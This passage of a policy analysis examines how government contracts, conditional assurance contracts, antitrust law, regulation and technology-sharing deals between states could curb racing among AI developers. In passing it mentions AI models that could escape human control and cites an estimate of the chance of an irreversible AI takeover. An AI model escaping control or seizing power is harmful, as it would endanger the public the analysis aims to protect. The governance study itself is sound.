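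This advice rests on a model in which a disaster harms only the careless developer, which fits a failed product better than a catastrophe. When s = 1.5 and r = 20%, for example, speed is better for the developers. But if each disaster also did outsiders harm worth more than two thirds of the prize, care would be better for society as a whole, and the penalty would no longer be excessive. The case for rewards over penalties is therefore weaker for catastrophic risks than the model implies.

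For everyday harms such as toxic output or bad advice, over-regulation can take another form. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found that minimum safety standards increase investment in safety, but that strict ones could slow adoption or drive the model's provider out of the market.

An experiment with people casts some doubt on how much the size of the risk matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe step and an unsafe one that moved them 1.5 times as far. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

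The rival's behaviour mattered more to players' choices. In the most detailed analyses, seeing the rival make an unsafe choice raised a player's odds of making one in the next round by 80% to 90%. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and a company's board may behave differently from a participant in an experiment. But the pattern fits the mechanism in Jensen and colleagues' model, in which a subsidy to one developer leads the other to cut corners.

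### Penalties only for those who commit

Penalizing only developers that have promised to be careful is one way to avoid over-regulation. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added this option to the same race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before starting, each developer can offer to commit to precautions, and the commitment holds only if both agree. Either the rival or an outside institution then penalizes a developer that commits and cheats, but not one that openly refuses to commit.

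When the risk is low, the developers that do best refuse to commit and move fast, so the penalties no longer suppress useful speed. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers commit, keep their promise and penalise those that break theirs. Refusing to commit brings little advantage in this range because developers willing to commit also skip precautions when their rival refuses. When the risk is high, developers take precautions without any commitment.

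A conditional contract has much the same structure, but the model leaves out any payment for signing, and its developers can see in the next round whether a rival has cheated. Penalties must also be effective, because some developers sign and then break their promise when penalising a cheat slows the careful developer just as much. An outside institution can penalise a cheat without slowing anyone else down. In one version of the model, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, and in another only to 1, the speed of a careful developer. Both penalties make developers more careful in the middle range, but the weaker one has less effect.

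## Whether public contracts speed development up

A conditional contract gives a developer money, customers or data along with safety terms. If these benefits help the developer build more capable models sooner, the terms must offset the risk from that extra speed before they reduce risk overall. The previous section showed that subsidies can raise risk in theory. Most of the evidence on contracts' effects in practice comes from defence and surveillance, and it largely supports the objection that contracts speed development up. Firms that win public research contracts tend to spend more of their own money on research, which economists call crowding in. The opposite, crowding out, happens when a firm uses public money to replace its own.

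### Research contracts and later orders

When a US agency pays a firm to develop a new technology, it often buys the finished product from the same firm without inviting other bids. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, call this guaranteed demand. Contractors in their data received an average of $18 million a year in research contracts and $93 million in other federal contracts. A firm may therefore add its own money to the research to improve its chance of winning the larger order.

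Belenzon and Cioaca matched $5.9 trillion of federal contracts from 1980 to 2015 to 4,520 listed US companies. Agencies may choose firms that are already growing or support firms in trouble, so comparing firms with and without contracts would not isolate the effect of the contracts. Belenzon and Cioaca therefore used changes in funding that had little to do with any one firm, such as the gap between the budget an agency requested and what Congress approved. They found that an extra $10 million in research contracts led the average firm to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on research. Cioaca (2025) estimates $5.3 million in *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*.

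The contracts increased scientific research but not patents. An extra $10 million led to 3% more scientific papers and 10% more renowned scientists on staff. Belenzon and Cioaca suggest that firms may replace their own spending with public money for work closer to a product. The increase was strongest for papers that rivals' patents often cited, so a contract may also speed up firms that did not receive it.

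Belenzon and Cioaca had to infer the effect of promising later orders, because agencies don't write that promise into research contracts. Of the firms that won a research contract, 84% later received an order without competition, compared with 35% of firms that never won a research contract. Research contracts from the Air Force, Navy and Army, which buy large amounts of equipment, led firms to publish more, but contracts from DARPA, a Pentagon research agency that buys very few finished products, did not.

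*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines public research funding more broadly, using data on industries in the OECD's mostly rich member countries and on firms in France. Because governments may favour industries that are already about to grow, it uses predicted changes in defence research spending, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's commercial prospects. According to Belenzon and Cioaca, the analysis of 12,539 French firms implies that an extra euro of public research money leads a firm to spend €0.85 more of its own.

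Findings differ across studies. Wallsten (2000), cited by Belenzon and Cioaca, found that awards from a US programme for small businesses crowded out the firms' own research spending. Cioaca found crowding in mainly among large firms, so the effect of public money may depend on firm size.

### Access to data

A contract can also speed up research by giving a firm data it couldn't get elsewhere. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, some of which worked for local police and other security agencies. A firm that analyses street video for the police can train its software on that video, then use what the software has learned in a product for shops.

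Beraja and colleagues compared firms before and after their first security contract. They counted a contract as data-rich if the local government had bought more surveillance cameras per person than the median. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor ones, an increase of 20% on their level before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 52%. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference.

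Firms with data-poor contracts also released about 5.8 additional commercial software products in the three years afterwards. This figure is weaker evidence of an effect, because firms may win their first contract when they are already growing.

Contracts may also speed up commercial development by spreading fixed costs, because a firm can reuse the software it builds to store and process government data in its commercial products. Beraja and colleagues found that firms with data-rich contracts did produce more of it. But the estimated effect on commercial AI products barely changed when they controlled for how much each firm could benefit from this software, so the data probably mattered more than the shared costs.

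A government could bar a developer from using public data in its commercial products. The ban would also have to cover models trained on the data, since a firm can benefit from a trained model without keeping the data.

### The contract as a prize

Firms may also speed up to win a contract. In 2020, NASA paid three companies $1 billion in total to start work on a lunar lander. The following year, it gave a $2.9 billion contract to only one of them, SpaceX. Blue Origin, one of the other two, then offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs to stay in the competition. Belenzon and Cioaca attribute the offer to the billions of dollars in later orders the winner could expect.

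Cioaca models this as a contest for a prize P. Each of two firms chooses how much effort e to make, at a cost of g per unit, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The first firm expects

P × e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − ge₁.

If both firms choose the effort that maximises their expected payoff, each chooses e = P/(4g). Each then spends a quarter of the prize, and doubling the prize doubles the effort. Four firms choosing in the same way would together spend three quarters of the prize.

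Cioaca estimates from movements in share prices that investors value a research contract at an average of 19 times its potential revenue. At that rate, one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI contracts would be worth $3.8 billion to a developer's shareholders, far more than the $22 million surplus estimated earlier. The figure is probably lower for AI developers, because the high values are concentrated among large firms that expect to manufacture what they invent, whereas AI developers already sell their models to private customers. Still, if the Pentagon's four AI contractors expect one of them to win a much larger order later, they may compete harder than the current contracts alone would justify.

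Developers seeking a government contract compete on whatever criteria the government uses to choose the winner. Choosing the most capable model adds to racing, while choosing the model with the best results in safety tests leads developers to spend more on safety.

### Money for safety can free money for capability

A grant that pays only for safety work can still speed development up, because the developer can often move its own money from safety to capability work. Suppose a developer plans to spend 10 on safety and 90 on making its models more capable, and the government gives it 5 to spend on safety. The developer can spend the grant as required, cut its own safety budget to 5 and move the other 5 to capability work. It has then kept to the terms, but total safety spending is still 10 and capability spending has risen to 95.

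| Terms of the grant | Total spent on safety | Total spent on capability |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 90 |
| 5 for safety, and the developer cuts its own safety budget by 5 | 10 | 95 |
| 15 for safety, and the developer cuts its own safety budget to zero | 15 | 100 |
| 5 for safety, and the developer must keep its own safety budget at 10 | 15 | 90 |

Lending computing power to developers can also speed development up. If a government lends a developer 1,000 chips for safety tests that the developer would have run on its own chips, the developer can use its own chips to train its next model instead.

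A discount on safety work is harder to divert than a fixed gift because it makes each additional unit of that work cheaper. A developer that receives a fixed gift smaller than its planned safety budget has no such reason to do more. This fits the earlier example, in which a discount for safety computing only lowered the risk of disaster.

No study has measured how much AI developers divert in this way. The nearest evidence is Belenzon and Cioaca's result for patents, which is consistent with firms replacing their own development money with public money. US procurement rules also allow contractors to recover some of the cost of their independent research as overhead on federal contracts. Unless the terms exclude such costs, a contract for safety testing could help pay for capability research directly.

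### Ways to limit the effect

A government can still pay only for safety work if it funds work that the developer would not otherwise do. It could require the developer to maintain its own safety budget, as in the last row of the table, although the developer might then relabel other work as safety. Funding work with little commercial value is more promising. Belenzon and Cioaca found that research contracts increased the kinds of research that firms could not easily profit from, and found no sign that this displaced research in unrelated areas. By analogy, contracts could increase research into safety methods that rivals can copy to make their own models safer. These contracts would add safety research but would not slow capability work.

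Capping a recipient's total spending or computing power would limit capability work directly and stop the developer from using safety money to expand that work beyond the cap. None of the three bodies of evidence includes a test of a cap, so the case for one is theoretical. In Gan's simulation, for example, a speed limit reduced risk much more than a larger safety share alone. A tight cap, like any slowdown, would also cost far more than a $200 million contract.

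Research on contracts best supports paying for verified results. Guaranteed demand partly works this way, because a firm invests its own money first and gets the large order only if its technology succeeds. The evidence suggests that firms respond by investing in what the buyer wants. If a government promised to buy only from developers whose models passed a demanding safety test, developers would have a similar reason to invest in passing it. Which budget paid for the work would then matter less, provided the test required more than developers would have done anyway.

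This support is indirect, since none of the studies measured safety. A developer can also spend the payment on capability work once it has passed the safety test. The promise of later orders also has to be credible. Belenzon and Cioaca found that crowding in weakened as agencies put more orders out to competition. Noncompetitive orders for products and services fell from 57% of federal contract spending in 1980 to 34% in 2020. A government that wants developers to invest in safety would therefore do better to put the promise in writing. It could offer orders to every developer that passes the test, so that they don't have to race for a single contract.

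### Developers with large private funding

The results from defence may not apply to companies with as much private money as the leading AI developers. Guaranteed demand matters most when a technology has few private buyers. *Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022) gives the example of lasers, which researchers first demonstrated in 1960. The Pentagon still accounted for 63% of the market in 1969, and large commercial uses came later. Leading AI developers already have large private markets, and public-sector customers bring in only a small percentage of Anthropic's revenue.

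A small public share does not rule out an effect, however, since federal contracts made up only 3% of the average contractor's sales in Belenzon and Cioaca's data. The size of the effect on an AI developer is also hard to predict because their estimate can be applied in more than one way. Suppose Anthropic received $100 million a year from the Pentagon, the average annual maximum under its contract, and that amount then doubled. The average firm spends an extra 47 cents for each additional dollar in contracts. If Anthropic responded like the average firm, it would spend another $47 million, about as much as it spent on computing each day in the first half of 2026.

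But the underlying estimate is in percentages, with a 1% increase in research contracts leading to a 0.06% increase in company research. If we treat all of Anthropic's computing as research, which overstates its research, doubling the contract would add about 4%, or more than $700 million a year. A $100 million contract seems unlikely to have such a large effect on a company with so much cash. Even if it did, the growth in private demand would matter far more.

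Giving developers something scarce could have a larger effect than giving them cash. The facial-recognition firms benefited from data that private suppliers could not easily match. Computing power or electricity could likewise speed up even a very rich AI developer. Safety terms and limits on use therefore matter more for these kinds of support than for an ordinary purchase of AI services.

Contracts may also matter more to smaller developers. Belenzon and Cioaca cite a study by Howell and colleagues, in which small firms that won Air Force research contracts on topics they chose themselves became more likely to raise venture capital. A similar contract could help a new AI developer enter the race, even if the same sum would make almost no difference to Anthropic or OpenAI.

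## Terms that bind only if rivals also sign

Paying developers separately is expensive. In the worked example, each had to be paid more than 19% of the prize to be careful whatever its rival did. A government may be able to pay far less by offering every developer the same assurance contract, which takes effect only if the others sign too.

### Assurance contracts

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A resident may refuse to help build it because the work is wasted if too few neighbours help, or because the dike protects the resident anyway if enough do. If the mayor promises to start only when enough volunteers turn up, nobody's work is wasted, but residents can still leave the work to others. If the mayor starts only when everyone has agreed, a single refusal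 stops the dike, so nobody can free-ride.

Developers race because they fear a careless rival or see a chance to overtake a careful one. Both can be reasons to refuse a safety contract, but a contract that binds only if everyone signs removes them. A developer that signs won't be held back while its rivals race, and one that refuses can't overtake careful rivals, because they will race too.

If the contract in the two-developer example binds only when both sign, and the government can enforce it, either both are careful or both race:

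| What a developer expects | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| If it signs | 47.5 | 35 |
| If it refuses | 35 | 35 |

A developer gains 12.5 by signing if its rival also signs, and loses nothing if its rival refuses. The government therefore needs to pay almost nothing for the signatures, compared with more than 38 for two separate payments. But it still has to enforce the terms, because a developer that signs and then secretly races has an expected payoff of 64 instead of 47.5. If the government catches every breach, the penalty must be above 16.5 to deter this, and developers that comply never pay it.

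The example assumes that the two developers are equally strong. A leader may prefer the race if slowing down would let its rival catch up. A leader that would win 70% of the time in a race, but only 50% of the time if both slowed down, expects 49 from racing and 47.5 from signing. To get it to sign, the government would have to pay it at least 1.5 or write terms that preserve its lead.

Anthropic has come close to making such an offer. In a mid-2026 essay, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (reported in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This condition is demanding because the company had several developers in several countries in mind.

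### Paying those who sign when others refuse

A developer that expects its rival to refuse gains nothing by signing, and even a small cost, such as legal fees, may deter it. If its rival thinks the same way, both refuse a contract that would benefit them.

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which pays those who sign if too few others do. Suppose the government promises 1 to any developer that signs when its rival refuses. If the rival refuses, the developer expects 36 from signing and 35 from refusing. Signing is now better whatever the rival does, so both sign and the government never has to pay. The promised payment should be small, because if it exceeded 25, the developers could do better by agreeing that one would refuse and sharing the money.

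*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested these payments in a laboratory. Groups of ten people had two minutes to pledge money to shared projects. In some versions, people who pledged to a project that missed its target received a bonus of 20% of their pledge. Bonuses for pledges in the first half of the campaign raised the success rate by more than 50%. Bonuses for pledges at any time worked about as well but cost more, partly because people waited until the last moment and then failed to coordinate. A government could likewise reserve the payment for developers that sign early.

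The method is less reliable when the organiser doesn't know how much each participant values the result. In one version of Tabarrok's model, these values are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. An organiser who wants the highest profit then asks for about half of a large group to sign, and the contract succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that for this reason such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions. A government that wants signatures from a few developers needs to know that each would gain from the deal, though it doesn't need to make a profit itself.

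### Outsiders, holdouts and late entrants

A third developer makes the arrangement more fragile. Suppose that, as before, a developer that races is four times as likely to win as a careful one, and that the risk of disaster rises to 40% if all three race.

| Number racing | Risk of disaster | A careful developer expects | A racing developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 31.7 | – |
| One | 20% | 13.3 | 53.3 |
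| Two | 30% | 7.8 | 31.1 |
| Three | 40% | – | 20 |

If all three must sign, each gains 11.7 by signing. But if the contract binds as soon as two have signed, those two expect only 13.3 each, less than the 20 they would get from an all-out race. Each would therefore need a payment of more than 6.7 to sign while the third developer races. Paying them separately would cost much more, since each would need more than 17.8 to be careful whatever the other did. The joint contract also halves the risk of disaster, from 40% to 20%.

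A foreign rival may be such an outsider, because a government can't easily make it sign. With the same risks as in the table, two domestic developers would sign without payment as long as the foreign rival had less than a one in nine chance of winning an all-out race. If the rival were stronger, the government would have to reach a deal with the rival's government to bring it in, or pay the domestic developers for their lower chance of winning.

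Requiring every signature also gives each developer a veto. If two of the three have agreed, the last can demand up to 23.3 from them, everything they would gain. It can also demand money from the government, which may value the agreement more than the developers do. A government can resist by offering everyone identical terms with a fixed deadline, but it must be willing to let the deal fail. A holdout that expects the government to go ahead with the other two will refuse, because racing against two careful rivals is worth 53.3 to it.

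New developers create a similar problem after the signing. A newcomer that races against two careful signers expects 53.3, compared with 20 if they were racing too, so the contract makes entry more attractive. To discourage this, the contract could release the signers if a developer outside it reaches the frontier. A newcomer that refuses to sign would then expect only 20, while one that signs would expect 31.7. But a single reckless newcomer could then end the agreement for everyone, and a signer that regretted its promise might finance such a newcomer.

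### Sematech

Developers that refuse to sign still benefit from a safer race, but a government can reserve other benefits for those that sign. Sematech, a research consortium set up in 1987 by the US government and 14 American chipmakers, worked partly this way.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the terms of Sematech, a semiconductor research consortium. Each member contributed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and the Defense Department matched the contributions with up to $100 million a year. Members also lent Sematech more than half of its 400 technical staff. They could leave with two years' notice. Equipment makers that developed a product with Sematech's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year, which gave chipmakers a reason to join.

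Sematech never covered the whole industry. It admitted only American-owned firms and turned away a US subsidiary of Hitachi. Executives from smaller firms, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers. Non-members and equipment makers objected to the one-year restriction on sales, and Sematech suspended it in late 1991. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their departure in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three said they were leaving because Sematech had turned from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers.

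Sematech survived these departures. It had never limited its members' own research, so staying did not make them fall behind. An agreement to slow down would be harder to maintain, because each departure would leave the remaining members slowing down while a rival raced. Two years' notice would help little if the departing member could race during that time, but a ban on racing until the notice expired would give the others time to react.

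Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with other chip firms from 1970 to 1993 and found that membership reduced a firm's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or roughly $300 million a year across the members in their data. They concluded that Sematech mainly saved members money by letting them share research that each would otherwise have done alone. In their view, this kind of saving doesn't justify a subsidy, because firms have enough reason to seek it themselves.

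The estimate is shaky. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found errors in the published results, including one estimate that should have been close to zero. They added more firms and five more years of data and still found signs that members spent somewhat less, but the margins of error were very wide. They also dispute the conclusion about subsidies, because research can benefit society more than it benefits the firms that pay for it. Better evidence that members valued Sematech is that they kept funding it after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

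AI developers could use a similar consortium to share safety tests. This would reduce the safety tax by removing duplicated work, and the consortium might need public money only to get started. But developers could spend the savings on making their models more capable, just as they could with a grant for safety work.

### Antitrust law

Sematech operated under a 1984 law that partly protected research consortia from antitrust suits. The current version, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, limits the damages that members may have to pay and directs courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms. But *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) points out that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. The Act could therefore cover developers that test models together but not developers that agree to slow down.

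The main obstacle to a joint slowdown is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits and harms. They treat others, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal *per se*, and an agreed pause in releasing AI models could look like one.

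Safety may not be a strong defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a developer could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

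The risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares four designs proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree with each other to pause | High, because a court may find the agreement illegal *per se* |
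| Each developer signs with a shared auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one model fails a test | Uncertain, but a court may be more willing to weigh the benefits |
| A law requires developers to pause | None |

A government contract that binds only if rivals sign probably falls between the last two designs. The government writes the terms, but developers can refuse them, so a developer that signs can't claim the law made it slow down. The condition that rivals sign also makes one developer's output depend on another's promise. Contracts to share test methods or incident reports carry less risk because they don't limit what anyone develops or sells, although exchanging commercially sensitive details could still be risky.

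Developers already face such a lawsuit. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

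The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The shared limits on AI capability that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November could raise the same legal question.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by leading companies to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that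 covers only today's leaders protects the public much less if it also raises prices or keeps out more careful rivals.

Clearer guidance might be enough for milder forms of cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones on February 23, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in the new guidelines. But guidance doesn't bind the private plaintiffs and state attorneys general who can also sue.

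### The Defense Production Act

The US government may already have a way to protect developers that agree to slow down together. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors to help provide for the national defence. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires the president to first find conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".

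The original law gave companies immunity for anything they did at the president's request under such an agreement, and the government approved 30 agreements within a year, according to the law firm White & Case (2020). In 1975, Congress replaced the immunity with a weaker protection, a defence that companies can use in court. A developer could therefore still be sued, but it could argue that it was carrying out an approved agreement.

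Recent agreements have aimed to increase production. One lets companies work together to secure the supply of nuclear fuel, according to the Justice Department. The Pentagon is using others to help munitions suppliers lawfully "essentially collude" to produce more, in the words of an official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026). An agreement to slow AI development would do the opposite, so the government would have to argue that unsafe AI itself threatens the national defence. That argument is plausible for models that could help make weapons or escape human control, but a court might not accept it.

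Section 708 would fit well with conditional contracts because the government could approve the joint agreement and pay the developers that join. However, using Section 708 depends on the president, whose administration has so far rejected the developers' request for an exemption.

### The AI Futures Project's proposal

Regulation would avoid many of these problems. The research group AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the July 2026 open letter from AI company employees, sets out four ways for the US government to control when developers reach dangerous levels of capability:

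- **A temporary pause.** The government could require developers to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training.
- **Fixed shares of computing power.** Developers might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- **Older models for AI research.** Developers could use AI in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, for example.
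- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month.

The group suggests starting with the pause, moving to either the second or the third option, and adopting the risk limit once assessors are ready. Under the second option, developers would have to publish most of their safety research. A developer that passed off capability research as safety work would then be giving that research to its rivals, so it would have less reason to relabel its spending.

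None of the options the AI Futures Project describes relies on public contracts. The group assumes the federal government will enforce them through regulation, and mentions taxes and subsidies only in a list of other possible mechanisms. It doesn't directly compare regulation with contracts, but it explains why voluntary arrangements are weak. Any leading company could abandon one and restart the race, and companies are unlikely to share sensitive information unilaterally when doing so hurts them competitively. The group also believes the government could require a slowdown almost immediately, although some measures might need an act of Congress.

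Regulation solves the problems of holdouts, new American developers and antitrust law, but it doesn't bind foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down at home is still worthwhile because the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, since Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. A slowdown would also give American companies time to improve their security, so that China couldn't easily steal their models.

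These estimates imply that a slowdown by the United States alone could last about a year at most. As an illustration, the group supposes that this would reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The numbers are guesses, but they show why the group also wants an international agreement, which could allow a slowdown lasting years.

The government could still use contracts to try out such rules before it has the power to impose them. The group recommends that the government and companies run a joint pilot in which developers devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, even 5% would be worth about $900 million a year, or nine times the average annual maximum under its Pentagon contract. Anthropic already does some safety research, so the extra cost would be lower. If the contract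 took effect only once Anthropic's main rivals had signed, Anthropic would be at less of a disadvantage for accepting it, and the government would have to pay for less of the work.

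## Payments and technology sharing between rival states

A slowdown lasting years would need the agreement of other governments, above all China's. A government could try to buy that agreement as it buys a domestic developer's. If the developer breaks the terms or the government doesn't pay, the other can sue. No court could enforce a deal between rival states, so it would last only while each state expected to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, argue that sharing technology can sometimes give both states enough reason to keep a deal when paying money can't.

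### Why payments can fail

If the state that leads in AI pays the laggard a single large sum to stop racing, the laggard can take the money and go on racing, and the leader can't get it back.

The leader could pay in instalments instead and stop if the laggard resumes its research. But the leader continues its own research while the laggard holds back, so the gap between them grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone and the leader has no reason to keep paying.

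If the laggard expects the leader to stop paying in year five, when the laggard will be too far behind to catch up, it does better to start racing in year four. The leader foresees this and stops paying in year three, so the laggard starts racing in year two, and by the same reasoning the deal never begins.

Payments can work in the model if discoveries are rare, because even the last stage before the leader stops paying may last so long that the laggard prefers to wait. Stafford and Trager found some cases in which both payments and sharing work, and others in which only payments do. Sharing has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is probably far away. AI research plausibly meets the first condition today, but the second is much more doubtful.

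### How sharing technology keeps both sides honest

Under Stafford and Trager's alternative, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume the race no further behind than when it signed. If the laggard does any research, the leader stops sharing and both race from then on.

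In the model, the leader gains certainty that it will reach transformative AI before its rival. The laggard keeps receiving useful technology without paying for the research. Both have fewer accidents because only the leader experiments, and technology it has already tested is assumed to be safe to share.

One of Stafford and Trager's examples shows how much the size of the gap matters. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. A discovery adds 0.9 per period for a state that has it alone, or 0.45 for each state once both have it. Each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each state that does research also causes accidents that lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period. The second column gives the laggard's chances, calculated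 by solving the race for these values.

| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Does the laggard accept the deal? | Does the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Yes | No |

Stafford and Trager describe a Goldilocks effect, in which the gap between rivals must be neither too small nor too large for a technology-sharing deal. A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. If it is three discoveries behind, the leader is confident enough to keep its technology to itself.

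It arises when a lot depends on the breakthrough and ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a hopeless laggard would continue its research. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large enough gap always prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts a deal or gives up without one. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the size of the gap.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If the loser of the race in the example loses 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share at any distance. The United States and China are hard to place in the table because the AI Futures Project's estimate of an American lead of four to eight months doesn't translate into a number of discoveries.

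### Cheating and what the model leaves out

Stafford and Trager also tested what happens when the leader can't observe the laggard's research. The laggard can then work in secret while still receiving the leader's technology, but it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the secret work. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. For others, such as when the breakthrough is many periods away or accidents are very harmful, secret research isn't worthwhile and the laggard keeps to the deal.

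If the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals instead. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that goes long enough without a discovery will have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader has run out or is cheating.

Neither version covers two states that are both unable to monitor each other. Stafford and Trager accept that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating. Inspections also show each state how close its rival is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in their model unless a small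 lead is nearly decisive.

For reducing racing, the model's largest limitation is that the deal doesn't slow the leader. Removing one racer may relieve the pressure to cut corners, but the model doesn't include a choice between speed and safety. It also leaves out additional states, sabotage and the welfare of everyone else. Stafford and Trager note that a complete ban might be better for humanity when a technology is dangerous enough. The laggard must also accept that its rival will get there first, which China might refuse to do whatever it is offered.

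A deal that narrowed the gap between rival states could raise or lower the risk of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. Helping the laggard catch up raises the risk if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, but lowers it if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable. This is because a capable state that is stuck behind is the most tempted to gamble on early deployment. Sharing safety research can also backfire in this model, since a state may respond to a safer technology by deploying a more powerful version of it.

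### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. Most of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear work. In return, Article IV gives them a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology.

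The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. They included several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the final text guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because these countries were close enough to building a bomb to be a threat but far enough away to value the help.

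Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the scholar Dane Swango rejects this account. Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential to winning support from countries without nuclear weapons.

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully explain this, because many countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Civilian nuclear help may even have made proliferation worse. Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that countries receiving such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help seemed harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann's later book examines cases including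 American help to Iran, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative.

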